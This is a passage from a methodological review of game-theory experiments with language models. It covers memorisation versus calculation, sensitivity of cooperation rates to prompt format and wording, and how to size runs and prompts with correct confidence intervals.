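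| The threshold fell | Qwen2.5-14B (from 33 to 10), Mistral-7B (from 50 to 45) |
| A threshold appeared at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| No clear threshold appeared | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 |
| The threshold did not move | The other three |

R1-Distill, a small model trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one, rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Neither kind of recall would produce this pattern, so it is good evidence that the model used the 40 points in the prompt. Its choices agreed with the payoffs 98% of the time, compared with a median of 61% for the twelve models.

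Bin Tareaf counts Qwen2.5-7B as moving only part of the way, which may be a little harsh. He reports a model's threshold as the highest offer it rejects, and when rejection pays 40, a model loses nothing by rejecting an offer of exactly 40.

Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, across 540 games, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40. In the original game, this behaviour would have looked perfectly rational, since accepting always earns more than rejecting there. The model may have been repeating textbook advice, agreeing to any offer out of habit, or missing the new rule. The test shows that it wasn't responding to the payoffs, but can't distinguish between these explanations because all three predict that it would accept every offer.

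Qwen3-32B accepted low offers in the original game. When rejection earned points, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting them would have earned 7 and 3 points more. Bin Tareaf calls this the clearest case of a memorised boundary, because 30 is close to the human threshold. But that doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B didn't show this threshold in the original game, which is where the human threshold comes from.

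Some concern for the proposer would explain both results. Suppose the responder values each of the proposer's points at an eighth of its own, and the proposer gets nothing after a rejection. Accepting an offer of x is worth x + (100 − x)/8. At an offer of 30 that is 38.75, so the responder prefers the 40 points it gets for rejecting. At 33 it is about 41.4, so the responder accepts. In the original game, where rejection gives the responder nothing, the same responder accepts every offer. This matches Qwen3-32B's behaviour in both versions and doesn't require any memory of human experiments.

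I don't think this shows that Qwen3-32B is mildly altruistic, since one threshold is easy to fit with one free number. Bin Tareaf used only one payoff for rejection, and a second would help to tell recall from calculation. If rejecting gave the responder 60 points, the remembered threshold would stay near a third, while the responder in my example would reject offers up to about 54.

### Defecting in the last round for nothing

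A result from the repeated prisoner's dilemma is harder to explain without recall. The game lasts ten rounds. In the C3 version, cooperation gives a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player does, so there is no reason to defect at the end. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds.

The first nine rounds make simple confusion a less likely explanation, because a model that had misread the payoffs should have made mistakes throughout the game. Qwen3-32B's mistakes came in the last round, where theory and human experiments both suggest that players would defect in an ordinary dilemma. In about a third of cases, the model seems to have applied a lesson about last rounds to a game where it no longer holds.

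Bin Tareaf found this kind of final-round defection in three of the ten models he could test. So a model can follow the payoffs for most of a game and still fall back on a familiar pattern at one point. This would barely change its overall cooperation rate, which for Qwen3-32B would be about 97% in this variant.

### Ten names in the same order

Bin Tareaf's naming-game experiment shows how easily a researcher can mistake position bias for recall. He had 24 players meet in random pairs and choose from ten names, and he counted a convention as established once 95% of the last 50 interactions matched. Six models reached that point after 50 interactions, the earliest his rule could detect a convention. In the five of these for which he kept detailed records, the first twenty interactions all matched, always on the first name in the list.

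In a standard simulation, simple programs needed a median of 2,076 interactions to agree on a convention. The models agreed about forty times faster and didn't seem to be negotiating, so Bin Tareaf first concluded that they were retrieving a convention they already had. This would have strengthened Barrie and Törnberg's earlier argument that such populations reproduce material from their training data.

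But every player had seen the ten names in the same order. Choosing the first name is a sensible way to coordinate with someone who probably has the same list, and it requires no memory of any experiment. When Bin Tareaf gave each player its own random ordering, the five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree. They still settled on the same name as before, so they also shared a preference for that name. Qwen2.5-7B reached agreement in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as with the fixed order.

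R1-Distill took no longer than before, but it settled on the name E instead of A, so the shared order had affected its choice of name but not its speed.

Bin Tareaf now concludes that the models do negotiate and that the shared order had hidden it. The control is convincing support for a narrower claim, that instant agreement was not evidence of retrieval. It is less clear how much of the slowdown came from the new ordering, because he also changed how the software handled replies it couldn't read. It had previously recorded the first name in the list, and now it recorded a random one. Random names create mismatches, which would slow agreement even if the models behaved as before. Testing the two changes separately would show how much each contributed.

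Bin Tareaf's openness about the error is a good reason to take SILICA seriously, but the evidence is still limited. It is a single-author preprint, and no independent analyst reviewed the code. The models have at most 32 billion parameters. Only one, R1-Distill, had training in reasoning, and it completed only part of the experiments. Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models. The contrast between R1-Distill and the rest suggests that written reasoning helps a model respond to changed payoffs, but he didn't run the obvious test, which is to compare the same Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off. Before his first run, he had also published criteria for judging the altered payoffs in three of the games, but not in the ultimatum game.

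### A less famous game

Experimenters can also compare a famous game with an obscure one that requires similar reasoning. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) chose the 11–20 money-request game partly because models were less likely to have memorised it. They ran it 1,000 times on each of eight models in early 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B.

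They compared the 11–20 game with the beauty contest, which is much better known. In the beauty contest, players pick numbers, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, often two thirds. Both games test how many steps ahead a player thinks. Earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. In the 11–20 game, the more advanced models all tended to ask for 19 or 20, which takes at most one step of reasoning. The most common choice among the 108 people in the original experiment was 17, which takes three steps.

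Gao and colleagues also asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions of each game. The models reproduced the beauty contest's instructions correctly 75% to 100% of the time and the 11–20 game's almost never. The models therefore did better at the game they knew, as one would expect if their earlier success came from memory. This doesn't prove that it did, because the games differ in other ways. For example, a cautious player can take a guaranteed 20 in the 11–20 game but has no such option in the beauty contest.

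Gao and colleagues then gave models the human results on purpose. When GPT-4 could look up the original paper, its answers moved closer to the human distribution but remained clearly different. After additional training on the human players' choices and reasons, GPT-4o's play became statistically indistinguishable from theirs. This is a useful check because it shows what a model's play can look like when it has learned the data.

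It also makes a later result difficult to interpret. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, the Qwen3 models came closer to the human distribution in the 11–20 game as they got larger. The smallest model's answers would have to move by an average of 5.7 units to match it exactly, and Qwen3-32B's by about 0.6. Larger models may reason in a more human way, or they may have absorbed more of the published results, and a close match in the original version of the game can't show which. Gao and colleagues had warned that their findings could change once a model memorised the game or their paper.

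### When the model misunderstands the rules

A model may play poorly in a changed or unfamiliar game because it misunderstood the rules, rather than because it relied on memory. When Gao and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices, two Claude models described the bonus as going to the player who asked for one more than the other, when it actually went to the player who asked for one less. Such explanations aren't always reliable, but if these were accurate, the models were reasoning about a different game.

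A researcher can check separately whether a model understood the rules. Fontana and colleagues asked models comprehension questions about the rules and the history of play, and compared Llama 2's accuracy under different versions of the prompt. In an altered ultimatum game, a researcher could similarly ask how many points the responder gets after rejecting an offer of 20. If Qwen3-8B answered "40" and then accepted the 20, misunderstanding would be a much less likely explanation for its choice.

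Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, separate three parts of a decision: what the model expects the other player to do, how it evaluates its own options, and what it chooses. This helps because a player with a wrong forecast can still calculate correctly. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 in the 11–20 game should ask for 19, even if most people ask for 17. A researcher who doesn't know the forecast could mistake that choice for shallow reasoning.

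These checks are limited because a model that can answer questions about the payoffs may still not use them when it moves, and it may mention a strategy without following it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its counts of words such as "Nash" in models' reasoning, which measure how often a model mentions an idea but can't establish that the idea produced the move.

### New and randomly generated games

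*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the models were reasoning rather than relying on memory, though it doesn't test them on an unfamiliar game. It accepts that they know a great deal about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but reports that in its tournaments different models had distinct styles of play and adjusted to their opponents, giving reasons for doing so. This shows that the models weren't all reciting the same list of moves, but they could still have been recalling strategies. Tit for tat adjusts to its opponent in every round, and a model can learn it from a single paragraph. Different models could also have learned to favour different strategies.

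Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes a stricter test. He suggests that models retrieve the theoretical solution to a well-known game, but have to compute in a truly new game and will make errors of their own. Before testing, the researcher should search the major public collections of training text to confirm that the game's payoffs and names aren't there. Teo did no experiment, and some evidence on cooperation already counts against his claim about well-known games. The theoretical solution to a single-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect, but in a study he surveys, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of such games, compared with 37% for people.

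Bin Tareaf says that his audit carries out Teo's design, but its task is easier in one respect, because an ultimatum game with a payment for rejection is still recognisable as an ultimatum game. The audit is therefore a good test of whether a familiar rule overrides the payoffs, but a weaker test of how models handle something they have never seen.

The choice of altered payoffs also matters. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) replaced the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma with those of a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation pays best but cooperating alone pays worst. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria in a stag hunt, so calculation could reasonably lead to either move. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B had also cooperated in every round of the ordinary prisoner's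 dilemma when they played against themselves, so making cooperation more attractive couldn't raise their cooperation rate.

Georgousis and colleagues' version of rock-paper-scissors is a sharper test. In the usual game, the equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time, as almost every introduction to game theory mentions. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stakes when paper meets rock, which changes the equilibrium to one fifth rock, one fifth paper and three fifths scissors. (Rock, for example, loses 3 points to paper a fifth of the time and wins 1 from scissors three fifths of the time, which averages to zero, as do the other two actions.) A model that still plays each action equally often is giving the answer to the usual game. Georgousis and colleagues report that their changed games exposed limits in how models respond to incentives, but they repeated most games only five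 times.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos avoided familiar games by generating 48 at random, each with two players, two actions and whole-number payoffs. They again called the actions Circle and Square. In the six games that were social dilemmas, the three models that had cooperated 100% of the time in the named prisoner's dilemma cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time, and Qwen2.5 72B never exceeded 1%. This is strong evidence that a cooperation rate from the named game doesn't carry over to other games with a similar conflict of incentives.

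Defection without the familiar words is weaker evidence of calculation. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection is the action with the largest number in the payoff table, so a model that just picks the largest number will look as if it has found the dominant strategy. Qwen2.5 72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, and Llama 3 70B in none. In the twelve games where the only equilibrium requires mixing the two actions, no model came close to it. Removing the familiar words stopped the larger models from cooperating automatically, but it didn't reveal a general ability to solve games.

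Current frontier models do much better. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates card games with betting, hidden information and unusual rules. In one of them, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards at a 50% risk of losing a chip. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games. The researchers computed exact equilibria for 27 of the games. In those 27, the frontier models did as well as equilibrium play would, while weaker models lost to it.

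A model can't have memorised the solution to a game that a program has just invented. It may well have learned general lessons from poker, and Shadarevian and colleagues say they want to measure this kind of transfer. Their results make it hard to argue that frontier models only repeat known answers, but they don't show how those models choose in a prisoner's dilemma, where recalling a familiar answer may be easier than calculating one.

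A generator also lets researchers draw new games for each new model, which helps because later models may train on any game that has been published. Bin Tareaf has released his altered games and the complete transcripts, which lets others check his work, but later models may also learn from them to reject an offer of 37. The betting games, however, are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss, so they have no cooperative outcome. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did generate social dilemmas, but they tested models from 2024. Neither study shows how often a current frontier model cooperates in a dilemma it has never seen.

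## How much can one prompt decide the result?

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that cooperation dropped when they renamed the actions Circle and Square. This is also a problem for studies that have nothing to do with recall, because two researchers who had each used only one of their prompts, but not the same one, would have published very different cooperation rates.

Let c(m, p) be the cooperation rate that model m would reach over endless runs with prompt p. A study with a single prompt estimates c(m, p) for that prompt. More runs bring the estimate closer to c(m, p), but they give no information about the rate under a different prompt. The usual confidence interval has the same limit, since it covers only the chance variation between runs. (How to divide a budget between prompts and runs depends on which of the two varies more.)

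The claim "this model is cooperative" covers many prompts. To support it, a researcher has to show that the cooperation rate stays about the same across prompts that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, or report an average over a stated set of prompts. The choice of set matters because prompts, unlike voters, don't form a natural population to sample from.

### Form and content

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change a researcher can make. A representation-level change presents the same information differently, such as in a bullet list instead of a sentence. A design-level change alters what the players know or how the experiment works, such as the size of the group.

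Changing only the layout of a prompt gives a player no reason to play differently, so any change in its cooperation rate is an artefact of the presentation. But telling the player to care only about itself gives it a good reason to defect more often, so an unchanged rate would be more worrying than a lower one.

Ye and colleagues accept the objection that experiments on people also depend on how the experimenter words the instructions, but reply that other fields have developed routines for dealing with this. In a multiverse analysis, for example, researchers repeat an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and report how often the conclusion holds. Ye and colleagues propose an audit scheme called TRAILS to serve a similar purpose for language models.

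### One persona in three formats

To show why such checks matter, Ye and colleagues had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each prompt included a persona, a short description of the player the model should act as. This persona was a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff. The researchers wrote it as prose, as a bullet list and as a table. They gave both copies the same version and ran each version 30 times.

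GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) gives a fuller analysis. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of its choices with the prose version and 23.0% with the bulleted version. The table shows how many percentage points each model's cooperation rate changed between formats.

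| Change of format | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Bullets to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

DeepSeek V3.2's rate fell by 7.7 points when the persona became a table, although it had barely changed between prose and bullets in the May figures, which compared only those two formats. The models also differ in which formats affect them. GPT-5.2 cooperates with the prose and the table but mostly defects with the bullets, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates less with either alternative to prose. No simple rule, such as avoiding bullet lists, would therefore make all four models reliable, and checking one model doesn't show whether another is reliable.

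The October paper builds on the same simulation settings, so it isn't an independent replication. But unlike the May paper, it corrects for the number of comparisons, and the large gaps remain significant.

Ye and colleagues also varied how the prompt presented the history of play, using a table or sentences, with or without summary statistics. This mattered much less. The largest difference between formats was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 13.8 points, which was not statistically significant but would matter if it were real. They tested the history formats only with the prose persona, so the history format may matter more when the persona is a bullet list.

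### Do the three personas mean the same thing?

The May paper describes the prose and bullet personas as differing only in surface format. Both personas are short enough to compare phrase by phrase.

| | Prose | Bullet list | Table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff | "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | As in the bullets, with the label "Goal" |
| Opponent | "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" | As in the bullets, with the label "Observation focus" |
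| Play | "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" | As in the bullets, with the label "Strategy" |
| Manner | "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | As in the bullets, with the label "Style" |

The prose and the bullet list use nearly the same words but give them different weight. The prose describes a player focused on its long-term payoff and adds staying competitive as a side condition at the end of a sentence, while the bullet list makes staying competitive a separate command, equal in rank to the payoff.

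The two aims can conflict in a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who always cooperate earn 3 points a round each, but neither finishes ahead. GPT-5.2 earned about half as much with the bullets as with the prose, a drop of 1.48 points a round, so it did much worse at the first aim on its list. A player who took "competitive" to mean beating the opponent might accept that loss.

Some of the 75-point gap could therefore be a reasonable response to a change of emphasis. The bullets and the table match more closely, since they contain the same four instructions word for word, but GPT-5.2's rate still differed by 74 points between them. The table's labels present the payoff as the goal and competitiveness as a matter of style, which is roughly how the prose ranks them. This might explain why GPT-5.2 played similarly with the prose and the table, but not why Gemini 2.5 Flash played similarly with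 the bullets and the table.

A researcher could easily treat the three versions as interchangeable, so the gaps between their results are a serious warning against relying on one prompt. But the claim that only the format changed is too strong.

A stricter test of whether two prompts are equivalent is to ask whether a careful player would have a reason to act differently given the second. The researcher can list the facts, aims and priorities in each prompt and have people who haven't seen the results compare the lists. A change in play can't by itself show that the prompts differ in meaning, because a researcher who treated every such change as proof would never find an artefact.

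A researcher could also separate the effects of wording and layout by putting the exact bullet phrases into a paragraph and the exact prose into a bullet list. If GPT-5.2's cooperation stayed near 23% with the bullet phrases in a paragraph, the wording would be responsible, and if it returned to 98%, the layout would be. Ye and colleagues didn't test these versions.

### How a few words can have such a large effect

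How much one prompt can decide the result depends partly on the temperature, which Ye and colleagues set at 0.3. If a new wording turns a one-unit lead in score for "cooperate" into a one-unit lead for "defect", the cooperation rate falls from about 97% to 3% at this temperature, but only from 73% to 27% at temperature 1. A low temperature can therefore make a model look consistent under each prompt while widening the gap between prompts.

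Repeated play can widen the gap further. Suppose two copies of a model each cooperate with probability q until one defects, after which both always defect. The expected cooperation rate over ten rounds is about 91% if q is 99%, and about 22% if q is 80%. In this invented example, a 19-point difference in the probability of cooperating in a single decision becomes a 69-point difference in the published rate.

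To see whether interaction between two models amplifies a small difference, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs, which always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit for tat. Changing the persona from prose to bullets moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 points against the programs and 75 in self-play, which fits amplification. But changing it from prose to the table had the opposite pattern, moving the rate by 59 points against the programs and only 1 in self-play.

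The May paper's payoffs show how extreme that second case was. Against a program that always cooperates, the scores of two versions of a player can differ by at most 2 points a round, and GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more with the table than with the prose. It must therefore have almost always cooperated with the prose and almost always defected with the table, even in the first round. Yet two copies with the table persona cooperated with each other about 97% of the time.

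Neither setting has any history in the first round, so the difference probably comes from the prompt. In the games against programs, the researchers told the model that its opponent followed an unknown fixed policy. In self-play, they told it that the opponent was another model with the same prompt framing. A player may have good reason to treat a copy of itself differently, so this changes the design of the experiment. But because the two settings differ in both instructions and opponents, we can't tell how much of the amplification comes from repeated interaction.

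A researcher who compared the prose and the table only in self-play would have found a 1-point difference and concluded that the format was harmless.

### Listing the actions in the opposite order

Swapping the order in which a prompt lists the two actions is a cleaner test than rewriting a persona, since every word and payoff stays the same. Bin Tareaf tried this on his open-weight models and found that much of the apparent willingness to cooperate in Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 depended on which action was listed first. After the swap, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points from 85%, and Llama 3.1's fell by 40 points from 94%. For Qwen3-14B, all ten runs with the swapped order had lower cooperation rates than any of the 30 runs with the original order, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

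A researcher can control for the order of the actions by using each order in half of the runs. Qwen3-14B's rate was 85% with one order and about 27% with the other, so its average would be about 56%. Averaging cancels the advantage that an action gets from its position, but the average alone would suggest that the model had no strong preference under either order. Reporting both rates avoids that misunderstanding.

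Bin Tareaf's full set of changes, across the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the naming game, gives some idea of how common such effects are. Representation-level changes produced a significant shift in 8 of 71 comparisons (11%), and design-level changes did so in 56 of 111 (50%). The representation-level changes included the layout of the persona, the presentation of the history, the order of the actions and the use of names instead of letters for the players. He concludes that most of the models' fragility is a defensible response to content, but that a minority is an indefensible response to form.

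The contrast between 11% and 50% is informative, but the 50% includes more than reasonable responses to new content. Bin Tareaf's design-level changes include a lower temperature, which gives the players no new information, and an instruction to reason step by step, which reduced Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points. He also included selfish and prosocial personas, and a shift in response to those is easier to defend. A selfish persona eliminated cooperation in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B.

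Bin Tareaf's 11% excludes comparisons in which every run had the same result, such as a model that cooperated in every round under both prompts. Including them would lower the percentage. But each changed prompt had only ten runs, so his tests could easily have missed modest shifts. For both reasons, the 11% is not a general probability that a change of format will matter.

For someone relying on one prompt, the size of the worst cases matters at least as much as their frequency. In the naming game, Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when its persona was a sentence and in none when its persona was a table. Llama 3.1 never formed a convention with Bin Tareaf's standard prompt but always did with the selfish persona, so that failure didn't show that the model couldn't coordinate.

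### Wordings that add something

Researchers sometimes describe the same payoffs in different terms, which they call framing. Lorè and Heydari (2024) compared the influence of framing with that of the game itself in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models and the Role of Game Structure versus Contextual Framing*. Researchers still disagree about what kind of change framing is. Ye and colleagues class it as representation-level, while Bin Tareaf classes it as design-level because it adds a judgement about the actions.

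Bin Tareaf's classification fits the prompts better. In Ye and colleagues' moral version, the choice is between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. It also leaves out the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", which could affect whether a model recognises the game. Their risk version describes cooperation as safer and defection as riskier. This is questionable, since a cooperator can score 0 in a round and a defector always scores at least 1.

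GPT-5.2 cooperated 19.3 percentage points more often with the moral version of the prompt than with the standard one. This may be a sensible response to instructions that describe defection as exploitation. Ye and colleagues partly allow for this possibility, because their audit treats framing as a condition that researchers should state when they make claims about cooperation.

If the moral version raised the cooperation rate by 19.3 points, the rate with the standard version can't have been higher than 80.7%. But GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time in the persona experiment, with the same prose persona and payoffs. Ye and colleagues print two somewhat different descriptions of the game, which may explain the difference. A short methods section could easily describe both conditions in the same words, even though their cooperation rates were at least 17 points apart.

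Rewording a prompt can also reverse the ranking of two models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun measured how often models bluffed under three wordings. Claude Haiku's bluffing rate was about 0.59 under all three, while GPT-4o-mini's was 0.08 under the first, 0.67 under the second and 0.65 under the third. A researcher who had tried only the second and third would have concluded that the wording made no difference.

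Pechon-Elkins and Chun acknowledge that the wordings differed in several ways at once, so their experiment can't identify which difference caused the jump. It is therefore hard to tell whether GPT-4o-mini's result is an artefact or a reasonable response. The experiment does show that GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate under one wording is a poor guide to its rate under the others, and that Claude Haiku's rate depended much less on the wording.

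### Choosing a prompt after a pilot

Researchers can also pilot several prompts and use only one in the main experiment. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* did this for its tournaments, keeping the most consistent prompt.

A pilot can expose instructions that a model misreads, or that lead it to answer in a form the software can't process. Using the same prompt for every model makes them easier to compare. If the results vary less between runs, the researcher needs fewer runs to detect a difference.

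However, the main experiment measures play only under the prompt chosen in the pilot. Unless the researchers publish the pilot results, readers can't know whether the rejected prompts gave nearly the same cooperation rate or a very different one. Low variation between runs with the chosen prompt can also make the model's behaviour seem stable in general.

Choosing a prompt for consistency may also favour extreme cooperation rates. If a model cooperates with probability c, the variance of a single choice is c(1 − c), which is 0.25 when c is 50% and about 0.02 when c is 98%. A researcher who judges consistency by how much the moves vary will therefore tend to choose a prompt that makes the model cooperate or defect nearly every time. That prompt might explain the game well, or one of its action names might just sound more attractive.

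A researcher who had piloted Ye and colleagues' three personas on GPT-5.2 in self-play would probably have rejected the bullet list as inconsistent and reported a cooperation rate of 97% or 98%. Readers would not have learned that a similar persona gave 23%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between prose and bullets runs from 62 to 88 points, which implies that the gap had a standard deviation of about 35 points across the 30 pairs of runs. The model cooperated almost fully when given the prose, so most of this variation must have come from the bullets.

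If a researcher pilots the prompts on only one of the models in a tournament, the prompt they choose may suit that model better than the others.

It is safer to choose a prompt by a standard that doesn't depend on the model's moves, such as whether the model can correctly answer questions about the payoffs. The researcher should set that standard before looking at any cooperation rates. If several prompts pass, there is little reason to keep only one, since the differences between their results are evidence of how far the finding generalises.

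Testing every combination of prompt elements soon requires many runs. Ye and colleagues' three personas, three framings and four ways of presenting the history would make 36 prompts. With 30 runs of ten rounds and two players for each prompt, that comes to 21,600 choices per model. They changed one element at a time, which requires far fewer choices but can't show whether two elements matter more in combination. A researcher who can't test all 36 prompts could draw a few at random and report the cooperation rate under each.

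## How many runs are enough?

After choosing several prompts, researchers must still decide how many times to run each one. In the simplest case, a model plays a single-round game ten times with the same prompt, each time in a separate request. If it cooperates in seven games, the observed cooperation rate is 70%, but a model with a true rate of 50% or 85% could easily produce the same result.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. One such method, the Wilson interval, includes every rate p that is compatible with the data. For an observed rate of 0.7 in 10 runs, these are the values of p that satisfy |0.7 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10), which range from about 40% to 89%.

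The textbook formula uses the observed 0.7 in place of p under the square root and gives 42% to 98%. It is unreliable when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. If the model cooperates in all ten games, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 observations. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

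Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many games. For a rate near 50%, an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points takes about 96 games, and one of plus or minus 5 points takes about 384.

### Why 300 choices can count as 37

These calculations assume that each choice is independent, which is rarely true in a repeated game. If one player defects by chance in round two, the other may retaliate for the rest of the game, so a single random event can determine many of the recorded choices. Counting those choices as independent observations is called pseudo-replication.

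Suppose every choice in a game of m rounds has variance s², and any two choices have correlation ρ. The sum of the choices has variance ms² + m(m − 1)ρs². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average, which is (s²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, measures how much the correlation inflates the variance.

With ten rounds per game and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. A player's 300 choices over 30 games therefore carry about as much information as 300/8.2, or 37, independent choices. The correct confidence interval is almost three times as wide as one calculated as if the 300 choices were independent.

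Longer games would hardly help. With 100 rounds per game and the same correlation, the 3,000 choices would still be equivalent to only about 37 independent ones. In self-play, the two players' choices are also correlated, because the players respond to each other and come from the same model. Including the second player doubles the original 300 choices to 600, but if the correlation between players is also 0.8, these are still equivalent to about 37 independent choices.

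The correlation between choices in the same run differs a good deal between models. Bin Tareaf reports how much each model's cooperation rate varied between runs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, which allows a rough estimate. Llama 3.1 cooperated 94% of the time, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between runs. If its 20 choices per run (ten for each player) had been independent, the standard deviation would have been about 5 points. The variance was therefore about 13 times as large as it would be for independent choices, which implies a correlation of about 0.6. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives a correlation near zero.

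In evaluations of other abilities, ignoring the correlation has made confidence intervals too narrow. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gave a model 100 mathematics problems, made either from 100 templates or from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 54%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error for reading-comprehension questions that share a passage was about three times the ordinary one on one test but only 1.1 times on another.

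Researchers can avoid the problem without knowing the correlation by calculating one cooperation rate per game and analysing those rates, so 30 games give 30 observations. Ye and colleagues did this with 30 runs per condition. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, and resampling whole games serve the same purpose. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for such calculations.

However, these methods need a reasonable number of games. When Qiu resampled whole groups of related problems, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten groups and 53% with two. Two long games therefore can't replace thirty short ones, even if the long games contain more choices.

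### More runs of the same prompt

Let σp be the standard deviation of a model's true cooperation rates across prompts, and σr the standard deviation of its results across runs of the same prompt. The average over P prompts with R runs each has variance σp²/P + σr²/(PR). A prompt affects all of its runs, so only adding prompts reduces the first term.

The table shows the standard error, which is the square root of this variance, for σp = 0.20 and σr = 0.10.

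| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total runs | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.202 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.022 |

Ten prompts run once each give a far better estimate of the average over prompts than one prompt run 100 times. The 100 runs would also make the estimate look much more precise than it is. An interval based only on the variation between those runs would extend about 2 percentage points either side of the estimate and, assuming a normal distribution, would contain the average over prompts only about 8% of the time. With ten runs of one prompt, the interval would be wider and would contain that average about 24% of the time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern in simulations, where intervals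 that ignored choices such as which prompt to use became less likely to contain the true value as the amount of data grew.

The right formula for the standard error depends on which prompts the claim covers. If it covers only the ten prompts in the experiment, the differences between them aren't a source of error, and 100 runs give a standard error of 0.01. If it covers other prompts of the same kind, the standard error is 0.064. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on one benchmark and its accuracy on questions of that type in general.

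Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, which correspond to prompts here. Treating each model's 495 answers as independent gave intervals that were about half the correct width for claims about new problems and about twice the correct width for claims about those 99. Even unlimited runs per problem would have narrowed the correct intervals for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

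Their models usually passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five, so repetition had little variation to average out. Other tasks differ. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11% to 34% of the variance to repeated sampling from the same model in a task where models listed alternative uses for plastic bottles. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that the main effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of grading model accounted for 44%. A σp of 0.20 is therefore an assumption to check for each game and model.

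Checking it also takes more prompts than most studies use. GPT-5.2's cooperation rates under Ye and colleagues' three personas were about 98%, 23% and 97%. They average 73%, with a standard error of 25 points. A 95% interval from three values has to extend 4.3 standard errors in each direction, because three values give such a poor estimate of their own spread. Here that is 107 points either way, so the interval rules out nothing. The three personas are enough to show that GPT-5.2's play depends on the prompt, but they can't establish its average rate. (The calculation also treats the personas as a random draw from some larger set, which they weren't.)

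A new prompt takes more work than a new run because someone has to write it and check that it means the same thing as the others. If preparing a prompt takes k times as much work as a run, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of runs per prompt becomes (σr/σp) × √k. With the values in the table and k = 100, the best number is five.

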